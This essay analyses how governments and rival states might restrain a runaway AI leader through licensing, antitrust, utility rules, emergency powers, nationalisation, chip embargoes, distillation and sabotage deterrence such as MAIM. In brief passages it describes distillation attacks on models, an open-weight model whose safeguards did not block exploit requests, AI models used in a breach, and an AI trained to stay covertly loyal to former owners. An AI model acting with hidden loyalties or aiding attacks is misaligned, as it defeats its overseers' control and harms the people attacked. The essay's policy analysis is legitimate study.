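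Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in the Washington think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The government finished the framework for reviewing models in August but has kept it secret. In October, Conner's article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), noted that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether participating companies can share their models with other governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as involuntary in practice.

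One legal objection is that the president cannot create a licensing system alone. A commentary on Just Security argues that courts would immediately block any permit requirement that had no basis in statute. But courts can do this only if somebody sues, and De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that the developers may have judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Cooperation did not fully protect Anthropic, which had shown the government its model before release and still faced export controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

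Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more relaxed view of the secret framework, which it suggests may not contain much because nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe. On this view, the framework is mainly useful for giving the government early notice of what is coming. The review would then inform officials more than it would restrain developers.

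"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because the company waited for approval it did not legally need. It is unknown whether the arrangement could restrain a company that refused to wait. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Conner worries that a president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, which could widen a lead instead of limiting it.

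A larger gap is that the review applies only when a company wants to release something, so it doesn't affect a leader that keeps its best model for its own staff. If approval became slow or unpredictable, more developers might keep their models internal, and outsiders would then see even less of what the leader could do.

### Breaking up a company whose main asset is a file

Antitrust law offers a more lasting remedy than stopping a product. But under the Sherman Act of 1890, a monopoly is illegal in the United States only if the company gained or kept it by improperly shutting out competitors. A developer that leads because its research is better may not have broken the law. And if it uses its best model only internally, a court may struggle to identify a market in which that model competes.

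The Google search case shows how slow the process can be. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta rejected this, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines during the case. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

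The lawsuit against Google took almost five years to produce a remedy, and the remedy did not break up the company. In some of Sytsma's simulations, an intelligence explosion gave the leader 100 times the follower's income within three years. After three years, a court moving at the pace of the Google case would still have been deciding whether the leader had done anything wrong.

If a court ordered a break-up, an AI developer's assets would be harder to divide cleanly than a railway's. A court could give a railway's northern lines to one company and its southern lines to another, and neither could then run trains on the other's track.

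| Asset | What a court could do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Give every new company a copy, or give them to one and order the others to delete theirs | With copies, each company has an equally capable model; with deletion, nobody can be sure that the others obeyed |
| Unpublished research methods | Let employees take what they know to their new employers | The methods spread to every company that hires someone who knows them |
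| Research staff | Divide them among the companies | Each company has fewer researchers, which matters less if AI does the research |
| Chips and data centres | Divide them among the companies | Each company runs fewer copies of its AI and takes longer to train the next one |
| Customers and contracts | Divide them among the companies | Each company has less income to spend on hardware |

The chips therefore matter most. Suppose the original company has a million chips and its next model needs 600,000 of them for two months, or 1.2 million chip-months. If the court creates four companies with 250,000 chips each, each will need nearly five months to train the same model. Each can also run only a quarter as many copies of the current model. A break-up would slow each company's progress and limit its AI workforce, but it would not make the current model less capable.

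Four companies might watch one another, and no single group of executives would control the whole AI workforce. But four organisations could misuse the model or have it stolen, and each might cut corners to get ahead of the others. A court would also have to stop them from merging again or sharing their data centres so closely that the division meant little.

The home government may not want to check the leading company. If a foreign rival is a year behind, delaying the company's next model could let that rival catch up. Investors would also object. Once ordinary pension funds hold a developer's shares, an announcement that threatens its value also threatens voters' savings. Anthropic was still a private company in June 2026, so officials could order the shutdown without driving down a public share price.

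### Regulating a leader as a utility

A government could leave the company intact and regulate the terms on which it does business, as the United States began to do with railways in 1887. Utility regulators commonly limit what a company can charge and require it to serve every customer on fair terms. An AI utility might have to sell competitors access to its best model as soon as its own staff began to use it, and at the same price it charged favoured customers.

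That last requirement would apply to the internal models that pre-release review misses. It could also reduce the leader's advantage from using its AI to build better AI, because competitors would have the same models. But if a model were too dangerous to release, the regulator could not safely require the leader to offer it to everyone. It would have to either let the leader keep the model for itself or stop the leader's own staff from using it.

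Controlling profits can give the leading AI developer a reason to widen its hardware lead. Regulators often allow a utility to earn a fixed return on what it has invested, so a utility that builds more earns more. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can encourage a company to invest too heavily in equipment. If an AI developer were allowed to earn 10% a year on its data centres, doubling their value from $100 billion to $200 billion would raise its permitted profit from $10 billion to $20 billion. A regulator could prevent this expansion by capping the number of chips, but it would need to know how many the developer had.

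Utility regulation works best when a government wants to keep using a service and mainly objects to how the owner treats customers. It would do less to restrain an owner who wants to use the AI for political power, since such an owner may not care much about prices or profits.

### Emergency powers

A government facing immediate danger would probably not wait for an antitrust court or a new regulator. Two American bills from July 2026 would give the US government clearer authority to act. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Because the bill covers development, the government could use it against a model that only the developer's staff had seen. The bill was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

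Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act once a "covered incident" occurs. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The powers in both bills depend on danger or an incident. A company that is years ahead but whose AI has not yet harmed anyone would not clearly be covered by either. Officials could argue that an extreme lead is itself a catastrophic risk, but the company would have strong grounds to disagree.

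An emergency does not by itself give an American president the right to take over a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so, and the government gave them back. The case shows that courts can act quickly when the stakes are clear. A president who can cite a statute has a stronger legal position.

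Some emergency laws would increase the state's use of AI instead of restraining the developer. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, to make manufacturers fill government orders before those of other customers. Using this power on an AI developer could give the government more of the company's computing capacity without reducing the company's lead.

### Public ownership

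A government that lawfully took over a leading developer would have to pay for it. The American constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property. For a company worth $1 trillion, compensation would roughly equal a year of American defence spending. The state could spread the cost over time, or buy only enough shares to control the company's decisions, but the price would rise as the company's lead grew.

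The government takeover of the East India Company, the English trading company that came to rule much of India, succeeded very late. Elizabeth I gave the company a charter in 1600. By the 1850s it had an army of more than 200,000 men.

Parliament tried for decades to control the East India Company. In 1773 the Company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament used the opportunity to impose rules on how the Company governed. Ten years later the House of Commons passed a bill to put it under outside commissioners. The Company campaigned against the bill, King George III opposed it, and the House of Lords rejected it. A milder law in 1784 created a government board to supervise the Company. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over its territories and army in 1858, after a large rebellion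 in India.

The British state took over the East India Company's rule in India 85 years after Parliament first seriously regulated the Company, and only after a disastrous rebellion. The takeover could succeed because the Company still depended on the state for support, including its charter, loans and troops to help put down the rebellion. An AI leader with its own money, chips and security might need much less from its government.

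The takeover also left power over most people in India about as concentrated as before. Much of the Company's army and administration now worked for the Crown, which ruled until 1947. The Company's directors chose 7 of the 15 original members of the council that advised the new minister for India.

Nationalising an AI developer could have a similar result. The government would acquire the weights, the chips and the people who knew how to use them, and with them the entire capability lead. The best reason to prefer public ownership is that an elected government must answer to voters, unlike a company's executives. But the government would then own the company it regulates, leaving as few outside checks as any other merger of a company and a state.

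Automation might make such a takeover easier, because AI staff could not resign in protest as human experts can. The government would still need to know whose instructions the AI followed, since the former owners could have trained it to stay loyal to them. Testing for such loyalty would be hard, especially if the government's own experts relied on the same AI.

### Leaders in another country

A developer that expects a break-up or a takeover may try to leave the country first. It could send the weights abroad in minutes, though export controls might make this a crime. Large data centres are much harder to move, so a company that relies on vast numbers of chips at home would find it harder to leave than an ordinary software company would, until it has built enough capacity in a friendlier country. Threatening to leave can still help it lobby, because governments want the jobs and tax revenue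 and do not want a rival state to have the AI.

Foreign governments usually have power over a leader's sales within their borders but very little over the leader itself. The European Union has gone furthest in writing this power into law. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can also evaluate a model for itself, and may start a dialogue with the developer before it asks for any of these measures.

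A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. A fine that large would matter to most companies, though perhaps not to one that believes it is about to gain a decisive lead.

If an American developer withdrew its model from Europe, it would lose its European customers but keep the model, its American data centres and its other markets. It could also continue to use the model for research. European businesses would lose a tool that competitors elsewhere still had.

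Europeans had just seen what losing access could be like. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that at a summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch off American AI overnight, it would damage both the economies built on that AI and the American companies. By issuing a withdrawal order, Europe would do some of the same harm to itself.

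Chinese developers pose a different problem because they often publish their weights. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models. US or EU authorities can forbid companies under their jurisdiction to offer such a model. But as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, even the developer cannot take back the weights once people have downloaded them.

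## Denying chips and catching up by copying

A state that has no legal authority over an AI leader can still try to narrow the gap by withholding what the leader needs to grow or by helping followers copy what the leader has made. Both methods have precedents, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. But almost all the evidence on chips comes from a leader denying them to a follower.

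### Who controls the supply of chips

Chips from one American company, Nvidia, provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These companies design chips but pay others to make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres and relies on machines and materials from several other countries.

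| Stage | What it involves | Main suppliers | Government that could cut off an American leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the processor | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | The United States itself |
| Fabrication | Making the processor on a silicon wafer | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography | Printing the finest patterns on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML | The Netherlands |
| Memory | Stacking memory chips beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (Micron is American) |
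| Rare earths | Refining metals used, for example, in the magnets of chipmaking machines | Chinese refiners, with about 90% of world output | China |

The suppliers nearest the finished product could hurt the leader fastest. If Taiwan stopped shipping processors, the leader would soon have no new ones to install. A Dutch ban on selling lithography machines could take years to hurt the leader, because TSMC could keep using the machines it already owns for as long as it could maintain them. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML makes part of each machine in California.

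### Four years of controls on China

Since 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to ship the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that 72% of AI computing power since that year has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

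The controls probably explain only part of this difference, because Chinese AI companies have much less money to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even so, after four years of trying, a country as large and determined as China is still far from replacing a few foreign suppliers.

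So far, the controls have protected a lead. Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies blocked smuggling and copying, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### Who could turn the controls on the leader

A leading company is easier to cut off than a leading country. Its own government could stop chip deliveries, and so could the companies that own its data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon. An owner that ended its contract with an AI company would take away chips already in use, which an export ban can't do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial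 Intelligence* (2024) notes that these providers did not seem to use their power for political ends, though they might in future. A provider that cut off a leading AI company would lose one of its largest customers.

Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands could cut off the United States as a whole only by acting against a country they rely on for their defence. A later section considers what such suppliers could bargain for. China has fewer ties to the United States to lose. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for those used in advanced chips. Within weeks, China suspended the rules as part of a truce in which the United States suspended one of its own export controls. The threat won a concession but did not stop the supply of chips to American developers.

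A follower that disrupts the chip supply could also damage itself more than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States.

### An embargo leaves the old chips running

Suppose outsiders did manage to cut off a leader completely. It would get no new chips, but the ones it had would keep training models and running AI workers. Outsiders would then have to wait for a rival to catch up. If the leader has R times the rival's compute and the rival's compute multiplies by g each year, the number of years until they are level is

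ln(R) / ln(g)

If the leader has 10 times as much and the rival grows 2.5-fold a year, this comes to about two and a half years.

The formula uses the growth rate of the total stock of chips in use, not of the new chips added each quarter. The two rates are close. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. The stock grew faster in 2025, when it roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

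The starting gap may be larger than 10-fold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. With a 16-fold gap and 2.6-fold annual growth, the wait is 2.9 years.

Chips also wear out. If a tenth of the leader's chips failed each year (an illustrative assumption) and the leader could not replace them, the wait would fall to 2.6 years.

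Better algorithms help the leader by letting it do more with the chips it still has. If both sides' algorithms improve equally fast, the rival catches up on the same date as it would without any improvement, but the leader is much more capable by then. At a threefold improvement each year, the leader's surviving chips could do 13 times as much after 2.6 years as its original stock could do at the start. If the leader's algorithms improve faster than the rival's, the rival takes longer to catch up or never does.

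| Leader's initial advantage | Rival's yearly growth in chips | Leader's chips lost each year | Yearly improvement in algorithms (leader / rival) | Years until level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5-fold | None | Equal | 2.5 |
| 16 times | 2.6-fold | None | Equal | 2.9 |
| 16 times | 2.6-fold | 10% | Equal | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 2.6-fold | 10% | 4-fold / 3-fold | 3.6 |
| 16 times | 2.6-fold | 10% | 9-fold / 3-fold | Never |

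A leader whose AI does its research might achieve a ninefold improvement. In Sytsma's simulations, even strong denial usually failed against such a leader. The embargo might not slow the research much either, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would greatly slow algorithmic progress.

The largest uncertainty is who gets the chips that the leader can no longer buy. The 2.6-fold figure is a world average, and any one rival's stock may grow faster or slower. If the world's present stock is set at 100, the United States has 72, China has 10 and other countries have 18. Growth of 2.6-fold would add 160 in the next year. If every new chip went to countries outside the United States, their combined stock would pass the American total in between four and five months.

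China alone, with Huawei as its only supplier, would add about 4 in that year. It would need about 16 years to reach 72 at that rate, or about four years if Huawei doubled its output every year. An embargo on an American leader would therefore work much faster if the chip factories kept running and sold to its rivals. But the best chips they make are American designs, so the United States could try to forbid those sales.

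### Reaching chips that are already in use

A government can sometimes restrict the use of chips that are already installed, too. Chinese developers have got around the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The rule applies worldwide, and a data centre may need permission even for chips it installed earlier if it starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already had these customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas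 computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Like the Fable 5 order, the rule may go beyond the Commerce Department's legal powers. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if the company loses overseas access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. Capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, the person said, and the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

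This is one anonymous account of what the company expects, and the rule allows for licences, so the delay could be shorter. But if Moonshot's rate of progress halved while American developers kept their pace, a seven-month gap would grow to about 13 months within a year.

Other developers may suffer less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He said 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

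The same method would have little effect on a country whose developers use chips at home. American law can reach the overseas companies that rent chips to Moonshot because they use American technology and are in countries that want to keep buying it. Outsiders have no similar leverage over a data centre in Tennessee unless someone built a lock into its chips beforehand. A later section considers such locks.

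### How long control over chips may last

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers or states defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states fail to deter or punish violations |
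| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods make limits on training compute less useful; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI that can operate and spread without people |

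Barnett's plan for restraint would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. It focuses on training because training a model takes thousands of times as many chips as running it. Inspectors can ignore small clusters until a dangerous model exists, but would then have to find and monitor every cluster able to run it.

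Better algorithms could remove this advantage. Barnett cites a range of efficiency gains from threefold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years at the low rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high rate. Barnett therefore thinks a government would probably have to restrict some AI research as well if it wanted restraint to last more than a few months. That would be hard to enforce, especially once AI systems could do the research themselves.

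The window could well be wider than this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year, from the best capability available at the time. As long as more compute makes better models, the best ones will probably come from the few developers with the most chips, however efficient algorithms become. Governments can regulate those developers through their hardware. Barnett also acknowledges that tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones, and that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature.

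The two arguments mostly concern different dangers. Control over chips could remain useful for a long time against one actor pulling far ahead, where the best available capability matters most. It helps for less time against a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon, because the amount of hardware required keeps falling. The case for a wider window also weakens if AI begins to improve itself, since the leader could then get a better model without proportionally more chips.

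### How far behind the followers are

Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. On its index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Other measurements are close to this average but differ on whether the gap is widening. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, showed the gap holding steady.

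By late November, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the same index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so these models' lag behind the best closed models indicates how far behind everyone else might be, including small countries that train no large models of their own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity that October. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten.

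These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot obtain for training. Most estimates also date a model from its public release, which leaves out the time American developers use their best models internally. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, and the true figure may be higher if those models are as far ahead as employees told Axios.

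A gap of several months can also mean a large difference in what a model can do. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models turned 20 of the flaws into attacks that gave full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

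### Learning from the leader's answers

The cheapest way to copy a model is distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's model many questions or tasks, records the outputs, and trains its own model on them. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits architectural changes.

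Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so protecting them from theft doesn't prevent it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the leader's chips produce the training data, which saves the follower's own compute. Once one developer has copied a capability this way, others can distill it from that developer's model.

It is hard to measure how much copying helps. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of it. The remaining six and a half months are close to the gap Epoch AI measured, but the estimate relies on a few experiments with DeepSeek's R1. ChinaTalk suspects that followers benefit somewhat more in total, because they also learn which research ideas worked and can buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

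American developers have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and trying to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collected 90–99% less data because of its measures. According to The Business Times, such safeguards have slowed Moonshot and helped delay the next flagship model from Zhipu (Z.AI). But Moonshot has reportedly begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. A leader with close competitors therefore can't stop this kind of copying on its own.

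Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and the actions that produced it. A follower can run the code and train its own model on what works. Writing software is the skill most useful for automating AI research.

A leader can keep all these outputs from followers by keeping its model internal. ChinaTalk estimates that if American developers held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose the chance to learn from roughly six months of newer models, so the true gap might not shrink.

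### Theft and open release

Stealing the weights would give a follower the leader's model even if the leader sold nothing. Publishing the weights would give everybody the model, but the leader has little reason to publish its best one. In practice, companies that are behind publish their models, and others can build on them.

None of these methods gives the follower more chips. If a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute stole the weights, it could run one million copies of the model while the leader ran 16 million, so it could do less research on the next model. If the leader then produced a better one, the follower would have to steal or distill again.

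Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that imitation probably could not make up for even a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that immediately understood a new method might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a great deal for themselves.

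Copying can still prevent a leader from being the only one with a particular capability, which may be enough for a rival that mainly wants to defend itself. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help fight off a breach by OpenAI's models (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can also stop millions of other attacks.

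Attackers can download the same models. When the two governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block requests to write exploits or carry out attacks. Epoch AI found that a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The follower's lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can exploit them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that time at about six months for the dangers posed by the strongest American models. A follower that closed the gap would weaken the leader's monopoly but would also leave hospitals and other slow-moving organisations with less time to protect themselves.

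## Sabotage and attack by rival states

A state that can neither cut off the leader's supply of chips nor copy its models fast enough might try to damage the leader's AI by sabotaging its training, hacking its data centres or bombing them. Such an attack would not require legal authority over the leader or help from its suppliers. But it would risk a war, and the leader might soon repair the damage.

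### Why the leader's promises may not help

War destroys things that both sides want, so a state that is falling behind can usually do better by negotiating. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why negotiation can still fail, including the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future power, but nobody can make it keep that promise later. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger is greatest when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, because the rising state may then be unable to offer enough today to make up for what its rival expects to lose.

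In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself before gaining a decisive AI advantage, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work once it had one. One possibility is to train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without this restriction. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

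Some illustrative numbers show when an attack would pay. Suppose a rival expects to get half of what is at stake if the present balance of power holds, and a tenth if the leader pulls away. An attack costs the rival a fifth of the stakes, whether or not it works. If p is the chance that the attack preserves the balance, the rival can expect

0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) − 0.2

if it attacks, and 0.1 if it does not. Attacking is better only when p is more than one half.

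Both sides could do better with a deal than with an attack. If an attack were certain to succeed, the rival would end up with 0.3 (half the stakes minus its losses from attacking) and the leader with at most 0.5. An agreement could instead give the rival 0.35 and the leader 0.65. But the rival has little reason to trust the agreement, because the leader could cut the rival's share to a tenth after pulling away.

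An attack is worth much less if it only delays the leader. Suppose the rival looks 20 years ahead, values each year equally, and expects the leader to pull away immediately if nobody stops it. Each year of delay is then worth 2% of the total stakes to the rival.

| What a successful attack achieves | Gain to the rival | Cost of attacking | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the balance for all 20 years | 0.40 | 0.20 | More than 50% |
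| Delays the leader by two years | 0.04 | 0.20 | Never worthwhile |
| Delays the leader by two years, with an even chance that the rival catches up for good | 0.22 | 0.20 | More than 91% |
| Delays the leader by two years | 0.04 | 0.01 | More than 25% |

If an attack takes great effort or risk and delays the leader by two years, it is worthwhile only if the rival can use that time to catch up. An attack that takes little effort or risk can be worthwhile even if all it achieves is delay, so rivals seem more likely to try covert sabotage than missile strikes, and they might try it repeatedly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller makes the similar point that defences which make an attack unlikely to succeed do little to deter it if trying takes almost no effort or risk.

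*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, argues that the race lacks the restraint that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. In its nuclear comparison, a first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if it does not. With I at 1 and D at 100, winning must be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, but 910 if the chance is 10%. The model assumes that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate at all, so waiting would not be safe. Fearon disputes this assumption in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He expects nuclear-armed states to remain able to destroy a leader's cities, and so sees much less reason to attack before the leader gets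 AGI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone might dominate its rivals or lose control of it, and either outcome could threaten the rivals' survival. They therefore expect rivals to disable any project that seems likely to succeed. If every state knows this, none has much reason to start such a project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

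Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They set out possible responses as a ladder of increasing severity:

1. Espionage against AI developers
2. Covert sabotage that slows or degrades the training of a model
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
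5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A leader could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground, but they estimate this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site or make other threats while the leader was still digging.

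States would have to work to keep MAIM stable. Each would need to understand how the others might respond, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States would need cyber capabilities good enough to avoid resorting to missiles, and would have to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They would build large data centres far from cities and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time to develop better ways of checking on one another.

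Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, and estimates the chance that the prediction is right. Taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the prediction is right. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney recognises that the three steps are not independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

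China might also prefer to let the United States go first and copy the results. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could then see an attack as counterproductive, because it would damage the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. This strategy is more plausible because Chinese developers already learn so much from American models, at least while the leading developer keeps selling access to its best models.

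### Can rivals see enough to act?

MAIM has drawn several objections, many of which Hendrycks answered with the researcher Adam Khoja. The first is that a rival may not know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials. A state could similarly miss a breakthrough, or it could mistake a large new cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Spying on a rival to judge its progress could also look like stealing its secrets to get ahead.

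Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already called a similar argument circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but a believable threat to obtain the inspections. To escape this circle, the state might have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI.

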